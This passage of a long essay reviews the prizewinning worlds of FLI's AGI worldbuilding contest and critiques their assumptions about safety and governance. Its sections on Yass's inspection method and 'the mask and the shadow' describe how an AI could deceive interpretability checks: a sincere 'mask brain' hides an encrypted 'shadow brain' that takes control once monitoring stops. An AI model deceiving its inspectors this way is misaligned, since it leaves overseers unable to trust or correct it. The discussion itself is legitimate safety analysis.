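FLI's rules forbade catastrophe, so the entries' agreement that AGI stayed safe is no evidence that it would, even for a reader who expects a slow takeoff. The same was true of peace. Critics can still examine how each team explained AGI's safety. Czynski complained that anybody who followed the rules had "written the bottom line first" and was inventing reasons for it. That is a serious fault in an argument about what will happen, but the exercise was meant to work that way, and it misleads only people who treat the result as a forecast.

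Kokotajlod had a more practical worry. Whether the future goes well depends partly on things nobody can choose, such as the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment, and whether small accidents give an early warning. Writers who need a happy ending will be tempted to assume that all of these turn out conveniently.

He compared the contest to asking for optimistic stories about COVID in January 2020. People would have imagined a less infectious virus, better masks and vaccines, and a public that obeyed every lockdown. A government that planned around these stories might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to hurt people and the economy but too weak to control the real virus.

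Kokotajlod therefore wanted entrants to start from realistic conditions and then describe the actions that led to a good outcome. The actions could be extremely difficult, since people can still aim for them. He wanted judges to mark down entries that relied on luck, which he considered playing on "easy mode". He thought it even more important to warn anybody who planned to act on the winning ideas. The organiser agreed that good outcomes were more interesting when they came from people's decisions than from luck, and promised to consider changing the rules. FLI's note of 21 January did not warn entrants against convenient background conditions.

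A commenter who later became a finalist returned to the thread and admitted to making new institutions, such as prediction markets, sound effortless to adopt when their adoption was unlikely. The finalist found many of the other worlds surprisingly gloomy about large corporations and the climate. But many contestants did not seem to realise that alignment was difficult, so their worlds were too optimistic about it by default. This is only one competitor's impression, but it suggests that kokotajlod was right to worry, particularly about alignment.

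The defender of the contest thought that an improbable story could still be useful. Somebody who gives AGI a 70% chance of ending in disaster can honestly write about the other 30%. An ambitious rocket company's business plan also seems unlikely at first, but people can use it to decide what to attempt next. The defender would have objected to a story with a 0.001% chance, because readers might come to think it more likely than it was. FLI did not ask entrants to estimate how likely their worlds were, so readers can't easily tell which kind of story they are reading.

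The same commenter also pointed out that a world could look excellent in 2045, the contest's end date, with new inventions arriving every month, and still be heading for disaster in 2050. FLI's prompt asked how AGI had remained safe "at least so far". Judges could reject a world that was obviously about to collapse, but if an AI system were hiding its intentions, the people in the story would not know, and the author might not have considered that possibility.

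At least one prize-winner found his own team's world implausible. Michael Vassar, who led a team that won a third prize, was a former president of the Singularity Institute, an early organisation working on AI risk. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast episode about the team's world, he said he expected AGI to develop much more slowly than it did in the story. He also found it "extremely contrived" that people in the story handled AGI carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival.

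## The worlds that won first and second prize

Kokotajlod had wanted the judges to mark down any world that went well through luck. The three worlds that won the largest prizes all contain some luck, but the entrants also worked out what people would have to do and were fairly frank about the parts they doubted. Mako Yass of Auckland, New Zealand, entered alone and won first prize with "To Light". Second prizes went to seven Cambridge researchers for "Core Central" and to Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley for "Peace Through Prophecy".

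In all three worlds, governments agree to control AI together only after something frightens them. In Yass's world, researchers frighten them on purpose by showing them a new AI system's predictions about humanity's future. The Cambridge team imagined scares over runaway AI systems, and Wagner's team imagined a brief war that military AI starts by accident.

### "To Light"

Yass studied logic, computation and linguistics, and he designs games about brokering peace. He said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that he had entered mainly because he saw people arguing that nobody could satisfy the contest's rules. He thought they had a good point but that their argument had gaps. He also shared much of their view of AI. He expected that if developers kept training more powerful systems, one of them would rather abruptly start making and acting on its own plans, and nobody would then be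 able to switch it off. He thought AGI would probably arrive about four years after self-driving cars, with no long period of household robots in between.

The early part of his timeline is therefore mostly preparation. AI companies begin to coordinate through a Human Alignment Taskforce before governments take much interest, and researchers release an open-source toolkit for finding out what an AI system believes, an idea they get from FLI's contest. By 2037 the average user of virtual reality (VR) spends almost 90% of their waking hours in it, wearing headsets the size of ordinary glasses. Interceptors that bring down unregistered drones kill 593 birds by mistake, a figure that Yass later listed among his jokes. One AI system learns to invent new materials and run the factories that make them, but it can't do AI research or improve itself. Yass included it because he thought such a stage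 was possible, though it might be short.

The turning point comes when researchers examine a new system and find that it predicts its own release would be disastrous for humanity. Governments and laboratories respond by founding the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence (AWSAI). Every institution that does advanced AI research has to join, and all the major powers take part. AWSAI stops risky projects everywhere and develops a safe AGI itself, with campuses in Taiwan and New Zealand. Such a ban would help explain how the world could live with AGI for years without upheaval, as the contest's ground rules required.

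AWSAI succeeds, producing a single AI that no rival could challenge. Yass argues that an AI that really had people's interests at heart would immediately hand control back to them. In his world, the system spreads through society and takes in everyone's wishes until it is more like a force that reconciles them than a separate being. He calls what remains Peace.

Daily life then changes very quickly. AWSAI's success produces Brightmoss, a pill that prevents most diseases and greatly extends life. It contains an engineered organism that lives symbiotically inside the person who swallows it. Yass expected this to disgust some people and chose a name that might reassure them, since people have long used mosses as medicine. Dove-shaped drones deliver the pills for free. Yass later noticed that they resembled drones in the *Terra Ignota* novels.

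A second technology, tempering, moves a person's mind into a stronger form, in which they can live indefinitely and think far better. Yass admitted he had no concrete idea how tempering would work, and did not think anybody today could know. Some tempered people move into huge structures around the sun, where large groups can talk with as little delay as possible. They promise never to block the Earth's sunlight, although Yass later doubted that they would value wild nature enough to do so.

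Every human also receives an equal share of humanity's future resources. To keep wealth equal afterwards, Yass proposed giving everybody excellent financial advice, which he thought might make further redistribution unnecessary. Advice probably wouldn't be enough, because people with the same shares and advice would still make different choices about spending and risk, and some would be luckier than others.

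His two stories show the transition from opposite sides. One follows someone six days after tempering. The other takes place in a retreat where people live without screens and a man calls Brightmoss "Apophys", after a flesh-eating fungus. Early reports had mentioned a superficial resemblance between the drug and the fungus, and a rumour linking them spread among people who already distrusted the drug, many of whom will die because of it. In a comment on Wagner's post about the finalists, Yass had to explain that Brightmoss did not really come from a flesh-eating fungus.

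Nobody forces the people in the retreat to take the drug. Yass said a good future had to leave room for them, but he also considered each of their deaths a tragedy and thought others should keep trying to persuade them. He later regretted not making clear how few people live this way. FLI had left open whose wishes should decide what counts as a good world. The story's answer is that those who refuse can stay as they are for as long as they like, and join later.

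Guillaume Riesen, the host who interviewed Yass, said the world stood out for its imaginative storytelling, high-concept inventions and attention to AI safety. He also thought it changed more completely than almost any other entry. The judges may have had other reasons for their choice.

### Asking a machine what it expects

AWSAI exists only because of the inspection that frightened everybody. Yass calls this a Demonstration of Cataclysmic Trajectory, or "demoncatting". After he reached the final, he published an appendix that explains the method much more fully than the word limits had allowed:

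1. Researchers learn to decode the form in which an AI stores its knowledge. They look for facts that any well-informed system must hold, and use the connections between them as clues. If two things share a colour and one is above the other, for example, they might be the sky and the ocean. With enough such facts, only one translation fits them all.
2. The researchers find the process by which the AI asks itself questions, and insert questions of their own.
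3. They ask what would happen if they released it. One of Yass's questions is whether anything like humans would be walking around in an Earth-like place 100 years after the AI gained unmonitored access to the internet.
4. If the answers are alarming, the researchers take them to world leaders.

The method relies on an AI having little reason to lie to itself, even though it may lie to people. Yass wanted to avoid the part of the system that talks to outsiders. He worried that this would be hard in large language models, which in his view learn how to lie before they learn to care what is true.

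The inspection in Yass's proposal can work without proving that any system is safe, because one convincing confession could be enough to make governments act. Governments are more likely to respond to a dangerous machine in front of them than to an argument about future ones. A reassuring answer means little, because the AI might have prepared for the question. The plan therefore needs at least one AI that is both dangerous and honest with itself.

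The questions also have to be very literal, since researchers may not be able to translate an idea like "human" into the machine's terms. Yass suggested counting places that contain calcium carbonate in the shape of a skeleton, along with certain other chemicals. Eggshells and chalk are made of calcium carbonate, but human bone is mainly calcium phosphate, so an AI that took the question literally might find no humans alive today. This mistake is simple to fix, but it shows how easily such a question can go wrong.

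A more serious problem is that a good future could also fail the test. In "To Light", people leave their old bodies when they are tempered, so an AI that correctly foresaw Yass's happy ending would predict far fewer skeletons. Yass noticed this but could not find a question that distinguished good upheavals from bad ones. He said "cataclysmic" instead of "catastrophic" because he feared that leaders might otherwise forbid every drastic change forever. But a company that wanted to ignore a confession could use the same ambiguity to claim that its AI merely expected people to choose better bodies.

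### The mask and the shadow

Yass worried most that an AI might prepare for the inspection by deceiving itself. He imagined it building a "mask brain" that would occupy most of the computer and sincerely believe it wanted to help humanity. A much smaller "shadow brain" would keep the original goal, perhaps in encrypted form, and take over once people stopped watching. Researchers who sampled the system's thoughts would nearly always find the mask brain's, and all the system's answers would be sincere and reassuring.

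Yass considered whether researchers could prevent this by never telling the AI that humans exist. He thought the AI would work out that they do, because a universe whose laws led to life, and then to people who built data centres, is a simpler explanation than one that just happened to contain a data centre full of training material. He based this on Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. An AI that knew it had makers could then guess that they might read its thoughts.

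He also did not think that researchers could trick the shadow into revealing itself by persuading the AI that it was free. An AI that thought it had escaped and gained enormous computing power could test this by attempting a calculation that required it.

More hopefully, Yass suggested that the mask might discover the shadow and remove it, or that researchers might catch an AI when it was intelligent enough to have readable beliefs but had not yet realised it needed to hide them. The second idea fits the rest of the plan better, because researchers need to succeed only once and many laboratories would be training many systems. But by Yass's own reasoning about data centres, this period could be very short. He concluded that he did not know how to prevent the problem.

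### Agreeing on what to build

Even after a clear confession, organisations that profit from AI would still have to be persuaded. When Riesen asked what would motivate researchers to look for dangerous thoughts, Yass replied that none of them wanted to die, but conceded that this didn't always affect their organisations' decisions. He wanted very large public funding for alignment work inside every AI laboratory.

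Yass hoped that VR would also make arms races difficult. If colleagues and strangers all meet in the same virtual spaces, he argued, people will work together across organisations, and it may become hard to keep organisations separate. This is one of the weaker steps in his argument, because governments that run secret weapons programmes already stop their scientists from speaking freely to foreigners by phone, and could impose the same rules on virtual meetings.

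AWSAI must then decide what goals its AI should pursue on behalf of people who disagree. In the timeline, a convention settles the method after a week of relaxed discussion. Yass wrote that he laughed whenever he reread that line. He included it because he did not want to predict endless conflict and perhaps help cause it. He also wondered whether any fair method would need exceptions for people who love cruelty, or for tiny groups willing to destroy everyone else.

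He hopes to find the method in cooperative bargaining theory, the mathematical study of how people who want different things can reach agreement. A standard solution by John Nash suggests why a week would not be enough. It chooses the deal that maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. Suppose two equal powers divide 100 units of wealth. If both would get nothing without a deal, the solution gives each of them 50. If one could get 40 by building AGI alone and the other would still get nothing, it gives the first 70 and the second 30, because each then gains 30 and no other split gives a larger product. The equal shares in "To Light" therefore require more than bargaining. The demonstration would also have to frighten the leading powers enough to believe that they would gain nothing by going ahead alone.

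### "Core Central"

The team behind "Core Central" came from two centres in Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Lara Mani, who studies how to communicate about risk, brought the group together. Two members, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, discussed the world on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast. The team members first worked separately on their own subjects, then tried to fit the pieces together. They thought this made the world feel more realistic because it had no single neat story. FLI also praised the world's messiness in its introduction to the episode.

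Unsigned reading notes hosted by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describe how AGI arrives safely in the team's world. As the risks become clearer, funding for controlling and understanding AI increases. A few scares over runaway systems then lead countries to cooperate. They require AI systems to be aligned and explainable, meaning that people can find out why a system does what it does, and they impose sanctions on nations that refuse.

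Meanwhile the EU becomes more like a single state, and trading blocs in South America and Africa grow into similar unions. The first AGI develops into a network that helps governments make decisions, and countries that stayed out see the benefits and join. By the end of 2045 the world is about to vote on whether to merge all countries into one. Because the vote comes at the end, the team can keep to FLI's rule about a balance between the US, the EU and China until the world might abandon that balance.

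The network is shaped like a tree, with Core Central at the top and thousands or perhaps millions of other "cores" below it. These look after areas such as health or education, or particular continents, countries and communities. The smallest ones deal with individuals, sometimes through an avatar. Each core has considerable freedom to act independently, because communication takes time. A signal in an optical fibre needs about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth, and an ordinary computer processor can go through some 300 million cycles in that time.

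Burden took the idea from octopuses, which have much of their nervous system in their arms. Shevlin compared the network to a theory of consciousness in which a central part of the brain settles differences between the other parts and sets a common policy. The BlueDot notes say their writer gave up trying to understand what the core was.

People living in this world have robot butlers, drugs that slow ageing, personalised education and AI friends on Facebook. They also have technology that helps them feel more empathy, and they still argue about justice and how to live well. Their recent history includes stand-offs with autonomous weapons. Burden thought that living through such rapid political change would be exciting but maybe a little intimidating. People in small countries might be glad to have their interests represented at last, while those in traditionally powerful countries might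 resent losing their status, and dictators would lose the most.

### One AI for every country

The team chose a single AGI because two could come into conflict. Burden argued that even if both wanted to help humanity, a slight difference in their values could become a serious dispute once superintelligent systems acted on it, with people caught between them. Ordinary AI tools such as chatbots would remain available, perhaps with more regulation, but tech companies would not be allowed to build a rival AGI.

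If slight differences between two powerful systems are dangerous, the world's own design has a problem, because its cores pursue different tasks and negotiate with one another. Riesen, who has a background in neuroscience, mentioned alien hand syndrome, a condition in which a person's hand seems to act against their will. His guests agreed that something similar could happen in their world. Core Central could overrule a disobedient core, but the more it does so, the less independence the cores have to respond to local needs.

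The core that works for a country is also part of a system trying to unite every country. Riesen asked whether such a core would be loyal to the people it served, and Burden was not sure how to answer. He thought the system might take unpopular actions to nudge society towards accepting a more unified world. The core's two roles create a conflict of interest, in the sense that Aguirre and his co-authors used the term for AI assistants. A government that asks its core whether to vote for the merger will get advice from a system that strongly favors it.

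Sanctions are another weak point. They may work on a small country that depends on trade, but the US and China are the most likely to build AGI and the hardest to punish. If either refused to accept the rules, the others would have to damage their own economies to put pressure on it, and might fail anyway. The snowball effect that brings in the remaining countries has the same limitation, because a country that expects to build its own AGI soon has far less reason to adopt somebody else's than a country that is far behind.

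Burden acknowledged that a single world government could make it easier to deal with climate change and nuclear weapons but might become totalitarian. He hoped that people would keep the AI in check and that it would restrain the worst human tendencies. This hope is most convincing near the beginning of the timeline, when governments can still do without the system. Once the cores help to run hospitals, schools and the economy, switching them off would hurt everybody. A mistake in the values of the one AGI would affect every country at once, and there would be no comparable system to expose it. The timeline ends before the vote, so the team did not have to describe a united world in which somebody wants to leave.

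### "Peace Through Prophecy"

Yass did not expect political reform to decide what happened with AI. When a reader complained that his world neglected direct democracy and a fairer economy, he replied that most people might be right to work on such reforms, but that depicting them as an important part of this history would not have been honest. Wagner's team, by contrast, made such reforms the most important part of its world's history.

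They started from the view that humanity is badly prepared for AI, as its slow and muddled response to the pandemic showed. Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, summarised their solution, in which governments adopt better ways of making decisions, with help from AI tools that find and analyse research. Other countries copy these reforms to grow as fast as their rivals, and each reform makes the next one easier to pass. This makes civilisation more capable, so it can recognise the danger of misaligned AI and act on it.

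One of the new methods is the prediction market, where people bet on future events. Suppose a contract pays $1 if two countries sign a treaty this year. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Someone with good reason to think the chance is 50% can buy at 30 cents and expect to make 20 cents on average. Their purchases push the price up, so it comes to reflect what they know. People who bet without knowing anything tend to lose money and have a reason to stop.

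Robin Hanson's proposal, futarchy, uses these markets to choose policies. Citizens vote on goals, and traders bet on which policies will achieve them. If citizens want longer lives, for example, and the government is considering a sugar tax, traders in one market bet on life expectancy with the tax and traders in another bet on life expectancy without it. If the prices imply 82.5 years with the tax and 82.1 without, the government introduces the tax. Traders in the second market get their money back, because life expectancy without the tax can no longer be measured.

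In a liquid democracy, each citizen can vote directly on a question or pass their vote to someone they trust, and can choose different people for different subjects. A nurse might vote on hospital policy herself, let an economist friend vote for her on taxes, and take that vote back if she dislikes how he uses it. This should bring more expertise into decisions than a referendum does, while giving people more control than they have over a representative elected for several years. The risk is that a few celebrities collect millions of votes from people who never check how those votes are used.

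In the timeline, these reforms spread while countries rush to monopolise AI and limit access to supercomputers. Developers keep releasing new systems with too little thought for alignment. In 2038, American and Chinese military AI systems react to each other so quickly that they start fighting and sink a few ships. The team called this the Flash Crash War, after the sudden collapses that trading programs can cause in financial markets.

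The shock leads to the Delhi Accords. Countries merge all the leading AI projects into one international programme, on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, to work on alignment and superintelligence. They suppress advanced AI research outside it and control the supply of computer chips. Controlling chips is one of the more practical ways to enforce such an agreement, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones and a large stock is hard to hide. The programme has a lot in common with AWSAI, but Yass's alliance forms in response to something researchers discover inside an AI.

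By 2045, AI in this world is close to human ability in general and well beyond it in some narrow fields. *Imagine A World* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about the entries, centres its description of this world on community. People have moved towards smaller, closer communities with more power over their own affairs, and many kinds of government exist side by side. AI systems eventually get to develop their emotional and creative sides too. Progress has been uneven, with many human setbacks.

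### Did the reforms make the difference?

How much the reforms contribute to the happy ending is unclear. The countries that have adopted them still race to monopolise AI in the 2030s, and only a war stops them. Wagner's team could reply that a scare only persuades governments to do something, and that a government with better judgement is more likely to do something useful. After a similar scare, a badly run government might ban the wrong technology, or blame its rival and speed up. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the reforms would not have been enough by themselves.

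Prediction markets are also least useful for the most important question in the story, whether AI will destroy humanity. A contract that pays out if it does is worthless because nobody would be alive to collect, so its price would stay near zero however great the danger. Unlike forecasters on Metaculus, traders also have to tie up money, so they would be reluctant to bet on anything decades away. Markets could still estimate the chance of smaller accidents, such as military systems firing without orders, which might have provided a warning before 2038.

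The speed of adoption is also hard to believe. Politicians would have only about 16 years before the war to accept institutions that take decisions out of their hands. The team explains this speed by saying that countries copy whatever makes their rivals richer. But it can take decades to tell whether a new political system has raised growth, and even then economists may disagree about the cause. The team also gave a role to charter cities, new cities with their own laws, where a country can try out an institution without changing its whole government. These would reduce the risk of each experiment but wouldn't produce results any sooner.

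Wagner offered another reason why rivals might cooperate. In this world, AI is changing so fast that nobody can tell which countries will end up ahead. He compared this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. They have a reason to choose fair rules because they might end up badly off, and a country that might lose the AI race has a similar reason to agree to share the benefits.

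This argument conflicts with the team's own reforms. Accurate prediction markets would show which countries were likely to win the race, and the leading country would then have less reason to sign.

The team also relied on convenient timing, placing the Accords a few years before anyone discovers a design for truly superhuman AGI. Wagner called this fortunate. If the war had come five years later, some countries might already have had such designs and would have had much more to give up by signing.

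## The third-prize worlds and other finalists

"To Light", "Core Central" and "Peace Through Prophecy" all depend on governments agreeing to control AI together. The other prizewinning worlds mostly rely on other things, such as the way people bring up an AI or the secrecy of one laboratory.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made a podcast episode about each of the eight worlds that won first, second or third prize. In its launch post, FLI promised two second prizes and five third prizes, but in its episode notes it also calls "Crossing Points" a second-place entry, which makes three second prizes and four third prizes. The judges may have changed the split, or the label may be a mistake.

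### "Digital Nations"

"Digital Nations" came from a team in Nairobi: Conrad Whitaker, who advises start-ups; Tracey Kamande, who co-founded a company that makes science fun for children; and Dexter Findley, who works in humanitarian aid and writes science fiction. Whitaker said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that they wanted to offer a less Western view, partly by putting figures in their timeline that other people might not think of. This was harder than they expected, and they finished the timeline the day before submitting it.

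Their first digital nation is Tonga. Rising seas force most Tongans to leave, and the United Nations recognises a Tongan state that no longer depends on land. It can still issue passports and its own currency. Other online communities then seek the same recognition. People can belong to several digital nations at once and leave whenever they like, so Whitaker thought there would be no clear line between a nation and a powerful club.

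Less than a year after the contest, another Pacific island state, Tuvalu, announced that it would become the first digital nation, and began by making a digital copy of the land it expected to lose first. The team had not known of the plan. The Future of Life Institute presented this as a sign of how quickly far-fetched ideas can become real. The team did well to foresee why and where this would happen. But Tuvalu was already a state trying to remain one, so its plan is no evidence that governments would also recognise communities that never had any territory, as they do in the team's world.

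It is also unclear how much a digital nation could do for its citizens. Whitaker listed a monopoly on violence and a fire service among the things a modern state provides. A digital nation whose members live in 40 countries can't put out their kitchen fires, so territorial states would still have to provide such services and collect taxes to pay for them.

### Raising an AI like a child

AI systems of the kind behind ChatGPT remain useful in this world but never become AGI. To test whether such systems could create new ideas, Whitaker suggested giving one everything people had written by 1905 and seeing whether it came up with general relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1915. In the team's world, AGI comes instead from machines that copy the structure of the human brain and combine memory with processing. Ordinary computers keep the two separate, a design named after John von Neumann.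 Whitaker would not have bet on this breakthrough but said the story needed some invention at that point.

By 2045 there are more than 1,000 of these AGIs, according to *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*. The team called them digital persons. People raise them in digital nurseries, with constant friendly contact, much as they would a baby. Developers who try strict control end up with stunted or even suicidal digital persons. Whitaker reasoned that people find their mistakes by disagreeing openly, and that anybody who can't disagree may rebel and become more dangerous.

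Riesen asked what the team would do if a harsh, controlling upbringing turned out to work better. Whitaker replied that he would have to find out why he was wrong, but found the idea hard to believe. His confidence rests on an analogy with children, and nobody knows whether it would hold for a machine. A team that believed in strict schooling could have built an equally consistent world in which the strict nurseries worked.

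The team also expected digital persons to understand morality as people do and to see themselves as part of humanity. Such a system would not want to turn everybody into paperclips, as a badly instructed factory AI does in Bostrom's example. But humans have the same capacity for morality, and some still do terrible things. Even a small risk per AGI matters when there are more than 1,000 of them. If each of 1,000 independently had a 0.1% chance of becoming dangerous, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

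One dangerous AGI might be manageable if it stayed about as capable as a person. The team therefore gave digital persons two psychological limits. They are reluctant to upgrade themselves quickly because they might lose their sense of who they are, and they become anxious if they think too fast. Whitaker said the team needed something to prevent a runaway increase in computing power. Kokotajlod had worried about this kind of convenient assumption when commenting on the contest. The limits would help only while everybody kept them, and a company or army that wanted a faster digital person would have reason to look for a way to remove the anxiety.

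Some digital persons start their own nations and invite humans to join. In the team's video, Kamande plays one of them, Mama Akili, who tries to persuade viewers to join but leaves the choice to them. Digital persons also help to reduce inequality, which hardly falls before they arrive. Whitaker hoped they would find answers to moral disputes that both sides preferred to their original positions.

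The team was less optimistic about the years before that. Several African countries open their borders to trade and grow richer, but their populations also grow quickly. One country ends extreme poverty in about 2038. The team's focus on climate came partly from what it saw at home. Whitaker mentioned four or five years of extreme drought in northern Kenya, and Kamande described two Rift Valley lakes that were merging. Kenya gets most of its electricity from renewable sources, so it has done little to cause climate change.

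### "Hall of Mirrors"

"Hall of Mirrors" depicts a world whose only AGI is almost completely isolated. Michael Vassar devised most of the world. Matija Franklin, a doctoral student in AI ethics at University College London, helped him judge what readers would accept and talked him out of including a rigged election that made a comedian US president. Bryce Hidysmith wrote the short stories and the music.

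In Vassar's interview for the Future of Life Institute, he and Riesen described the AGI, Siren, which belongs to Google's laboratory DeepMind. DeepMind screens everyone who works with Siren and monitors even those who have only heard its music. Siren has also written books on a few carefully chosen subjects. Vassar believed the world would end almost immediately if Siren had more than a tiny influence on it. He thought using an AGI safely would require thousands of years' worth of progress in philosophy, which nobody could achieve in 20 years.

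Narrower AI systems do everything else. They perform most tasks that people can measure and grade nearly as well as respected experts, but Siren is the only AI that could do important original mathematics or physics. In Vassar's example, the best AI doctor might be as good as the doctor a US president has now, but not as good as the one a leading doctor would choose, because leading doctors know who is really best.

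Most people in this world can't tell such systems from AGI. This confusion helps keep the world safe, because it is one reason almost nobody outside DeepMind pays for AGI research. The protection seems fragile, since Vassar also imagined a capable and united Chinese government, which would have strong reasons to build its own Siren as soon as its officials understood the difference.

### Living in a bubble

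The narrow systems shape what people believe. Children in "Hall of Mirrors" can get unlimited attention from commercial and free AI products, and the products that reach them first largely determine which version of reality they grow up in. The biggest of these media bubbles is Chinese. Machines there watch people closely and help them express gratitude to their parents in traditional ways. Vassar guessed that the second biggest might consist of hundreds of millions of people living in pornographic worlds, with AI effectively controlling their minds.

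Institutions have decayed too, especially in the US, where only companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart can still organise anything on a large scale. The dollar collapses in the 2030s. Cryptocurrency hides wealth so well that gangs of kidnappers keep some of the best records of who is rich, and start-ups buy these records to find investors. Most people owe more than they own but still get more credit because the government considers this good economic policy.

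Yet people live fairly comfortably. Energy is almost free and travel is cheap. Vassar thought nearly everyone would learn at least four or five times faster than today, with better teaching and perhaps drugs. AI could do all office work in theory, but people keep their jobs, spend their days on office politics, and recover with the help of AI therapists. Vassar guessed deaths from overdoses and similar causes would fall to a third or a quarter of the present rate.

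It is debatable whether such a world meets FLI's requirement to be aspirational. Vassar argued that even an exploitative bubble has to keep its inhabitants healthy enough to go on receiving government benefits, but that guarantees them very little. Asking the inhabitants wouldn't settle the question, because the AI that keeps them in the bubble also influences how they feel about it.

Vassar thought it more than 70% likely, and perhaps more than 80%, that this society would fall apart well before reaching the state he described. He said he had tried to avoid assumptions that were less than about 10% likely. The world as a whole could still be much less likely than that, since three independent assumptions at 10% each would all come true only once in a thousand cases.

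The two short stories hint at how Siren's isolation might end. In one, someone produces music of superhuman quality, and in the other, someone listens to it. The companies allow this because they reasonably assume that music can't endanger humanity. Wagner recommended the writing and the accompanying music for showing what it might be like to experience such art. Vassar meant the stories to suggest that a calm world with even one AGI is extremely unstable.

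### "Computing Counsel"

"Computing Counsel" also deals with the media, but its team was more hopeful about the outcome of the conflict. According to the podcast, the team members were Mark L, a machine-learning expert; Patrick B, a mechanical engineer and graphic designer; and Natalia C, a biological anthropologist.

In the world that the Future of Life Institute describes, advertisers and the makers of ad-filtering software keep improving their technology in response to each other, until their competition ends the internet as people know it. AI also produces art so closely tailored to individuals that some become addicted, while others boycott media technology altogether. Social networks become smaller and closer. People embrace or avoid AI tools according to their religion or philosophy.

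Companies also turn against each other and try to transfer their competitors' wealth to their own customers. FLI thought that these conflicts, though messy, mostly benefited people. For example, a phone company could offer its customers an AI adviser that finds every refund their banks owe them. The banks would lose money, the customers would gain, and more people would sign up with the phone company.

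This suggests that rivalry between companies could partly provide the loyal assistant that Aguirre and his colleagues wanted to secure by law. But a phone company has no reason to give customers an adviser that finds the refunds the company owes them, so customers would need advisers from several rivals or from somebody with nothing to sell. They would also be worse off if the companies agreed to leave each other alone.

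New kinds of AI give people better information and advice, and later become beings with whom people can have genuine relationships. FLI focuses on these social effects in its account and does not mention how people keep the more advanced systems safe.

### "AI for the People"

In his guide to the finalists, Wagner recommends a four-page comic about a future with government by lottery and AI that lets people talk to animals. He calls it an "activist/leftist vision". The comic was almost certainly part of "AI for the People", a third-prize entry with the same two features. Its team was Chi Rainer Bornfree, a writer with a doctorate in rhetoric, her husband Micah White, who co-created the Occupy Wall Street protests, and the comic artist J.R. Harris.

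In this world, committees of randomly selected citizens make the laws. This system is called government by lottery, or sortition, and it resembles how courts in many countries choose juries. Its main attraction is that such a committee resembles the population. If half the population is female, a random committee of 100 will have between 40 and 60 women about 96% of the time. Members also don't need donors or a party to get their seats.

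The usual objection is that committee members are beginners who have to rely on whoever explains the subject to them. In 2045 the explainer would often be an AI system, so its makers could influence every committee without winning any votes. The government could reduce this risk by giving each committee several AI advisers from different makers and letting members compare their answers.

People in this world can also earn money by selling their personal data online. This gives them a share of what technology companies now earn from it, although the choice is less free for someone who can't pay the rent. A person who sells a contact list or genetic test results also reveals something about friends and relatives who never agreed to the sale.

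The Future of Life Institute called speech with animals the biggest surprise in this world. Talking with animals makes people reconsider humanity's place in the universe, and the interests of humans, animals, AI systems and the environment gradually become hard to separate. It also makes it harder to decide whose wishes should count, because animals have wishes too. If cows could object to being eaten, a committee of randomly chosen citizens would have to decide how to respond, and in most countries nearly all its members would eat meat.

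### "Crossing Points"

The "Crossing Points" team had five members. Elaine Czech and Vanessa Hanschke, who took part in the podcast, were researchers at the University of Bristol. Czech studied how accessible technology is to older people, and Hanschke studied how people who build AI try to do so responsibly. Tashi Namgyal was also at Bristol, Susan Lechelt was at the University of Edinburgh, and Nicol Ogston was a British civil servant.

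The team was interested in how technology affects people its designers never thought about. Their characters range from city families in Indonesia to anti-technology extremists in America, and the team thought even the extremists had something to teach. Daily life in their world includes hybrid 3D-printed meat and television programmes in which AI systems debate philosophy. People haven't changed much and still have the same blind spots.

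The most advanced AGIs are large, expensive and awkward to use. Governments regulate them heavily, and people mostly consult them in special settings, like oracles. This arrangement is sensible while the machines are so expensive, because regulators have few owners to watch. It would be harder to maintain if the cost fell.

Most manual jobs disappear. Countries still want to fight each other, so they do it in a high-stakes virtual competition. But a country that lost a virtual war over something it really cared about could refuse to accept the result, and the winner would then have to give up or use real weapons.

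Involving more kinds of people in design should help developers find some harms early. A team that tests a voice assistant with older people will notice if the assistant can't understand them. It is less clear that this would help with an AGI that hides its goals, because every tester would see the same good behaviour.

### Rapple's world and other finalists

Rebecca Rapple, a finalist who missed the top prizes, went further than any of the eight winners in connecting people to a machine. In her world, an AGI called TAI has a direct link to nearly every human brain. People regularly plug into COMMUNITAS, an ecstatic group experience in which they share one another's experiences through TAI. Humans don't directly control TAI, but TAI has said that "she loves every soul", and people trust her.

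TAI also invented the world's main currency, Contribucks. People earn it by doing things that benefit society, and it loses value the longer they keep it, a charge on holding money that economists call demurrage. If the currency lost 1% of its value a month, 100 Contribucks would be worth about 89 after a year and 55 after five. People would have a reason to spend or give away their money quickly. The rich could still store wealth in land or gold, unless TAI dealt with those too.

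Somebody has to decide which actions benefit society and so earn the currency. If TAI decides, she controls what people earn as well as having access to their brains. People's trust in her is poor evidence that she deserves it, since a machine connected to their brains might be able to produce that trust. Rapple told IEEE Spectrum that her world starts from the assumption that AI has to help people become better to themselves, their neighbours and the planet. Rapple's account of what a good AI would do is attractive, but people in her world would find it very hard to tell a good TAI from a bad one.

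A team from the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, was in the fourth-place group. Di Berardo (2022) reported that the team's video had received more than 1,000 visits and 100 likes, and that the contest had drawn about 500 registrations, from which 144 groups finished an entry. Fewer than a third of registrants finished if each registration was for a group, but about 70% did if each was for a person, since 352 people took part in the end.

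### The eight prizewinners compared

| World and prize | One AI or many | Who controls the most advanced AI | Main safety mechanism | What happens to states | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To Light", first | One AGI with no rival | An international alliance, then the AGI on everyone's behalf | Inspecting AI systems' expectations and stopping risky projects | The major powers join the alliance | Some people refuse a life-saving drug and die |
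| "Core Central", second | One AGI made up of many cores | Its central core, with governments as users | Rules that AI be aligned and explainable, with sanctions | They prepare to vote on merging into one | Stand-offs with autonomous weapons; powerful countries lose status |
| "Peace Through Prophecy", second | Many, with advanced research in one programme | An international programme | Controls on chips and on outside research | Many forms of government, with stronger local communities | AI starts a brief war |
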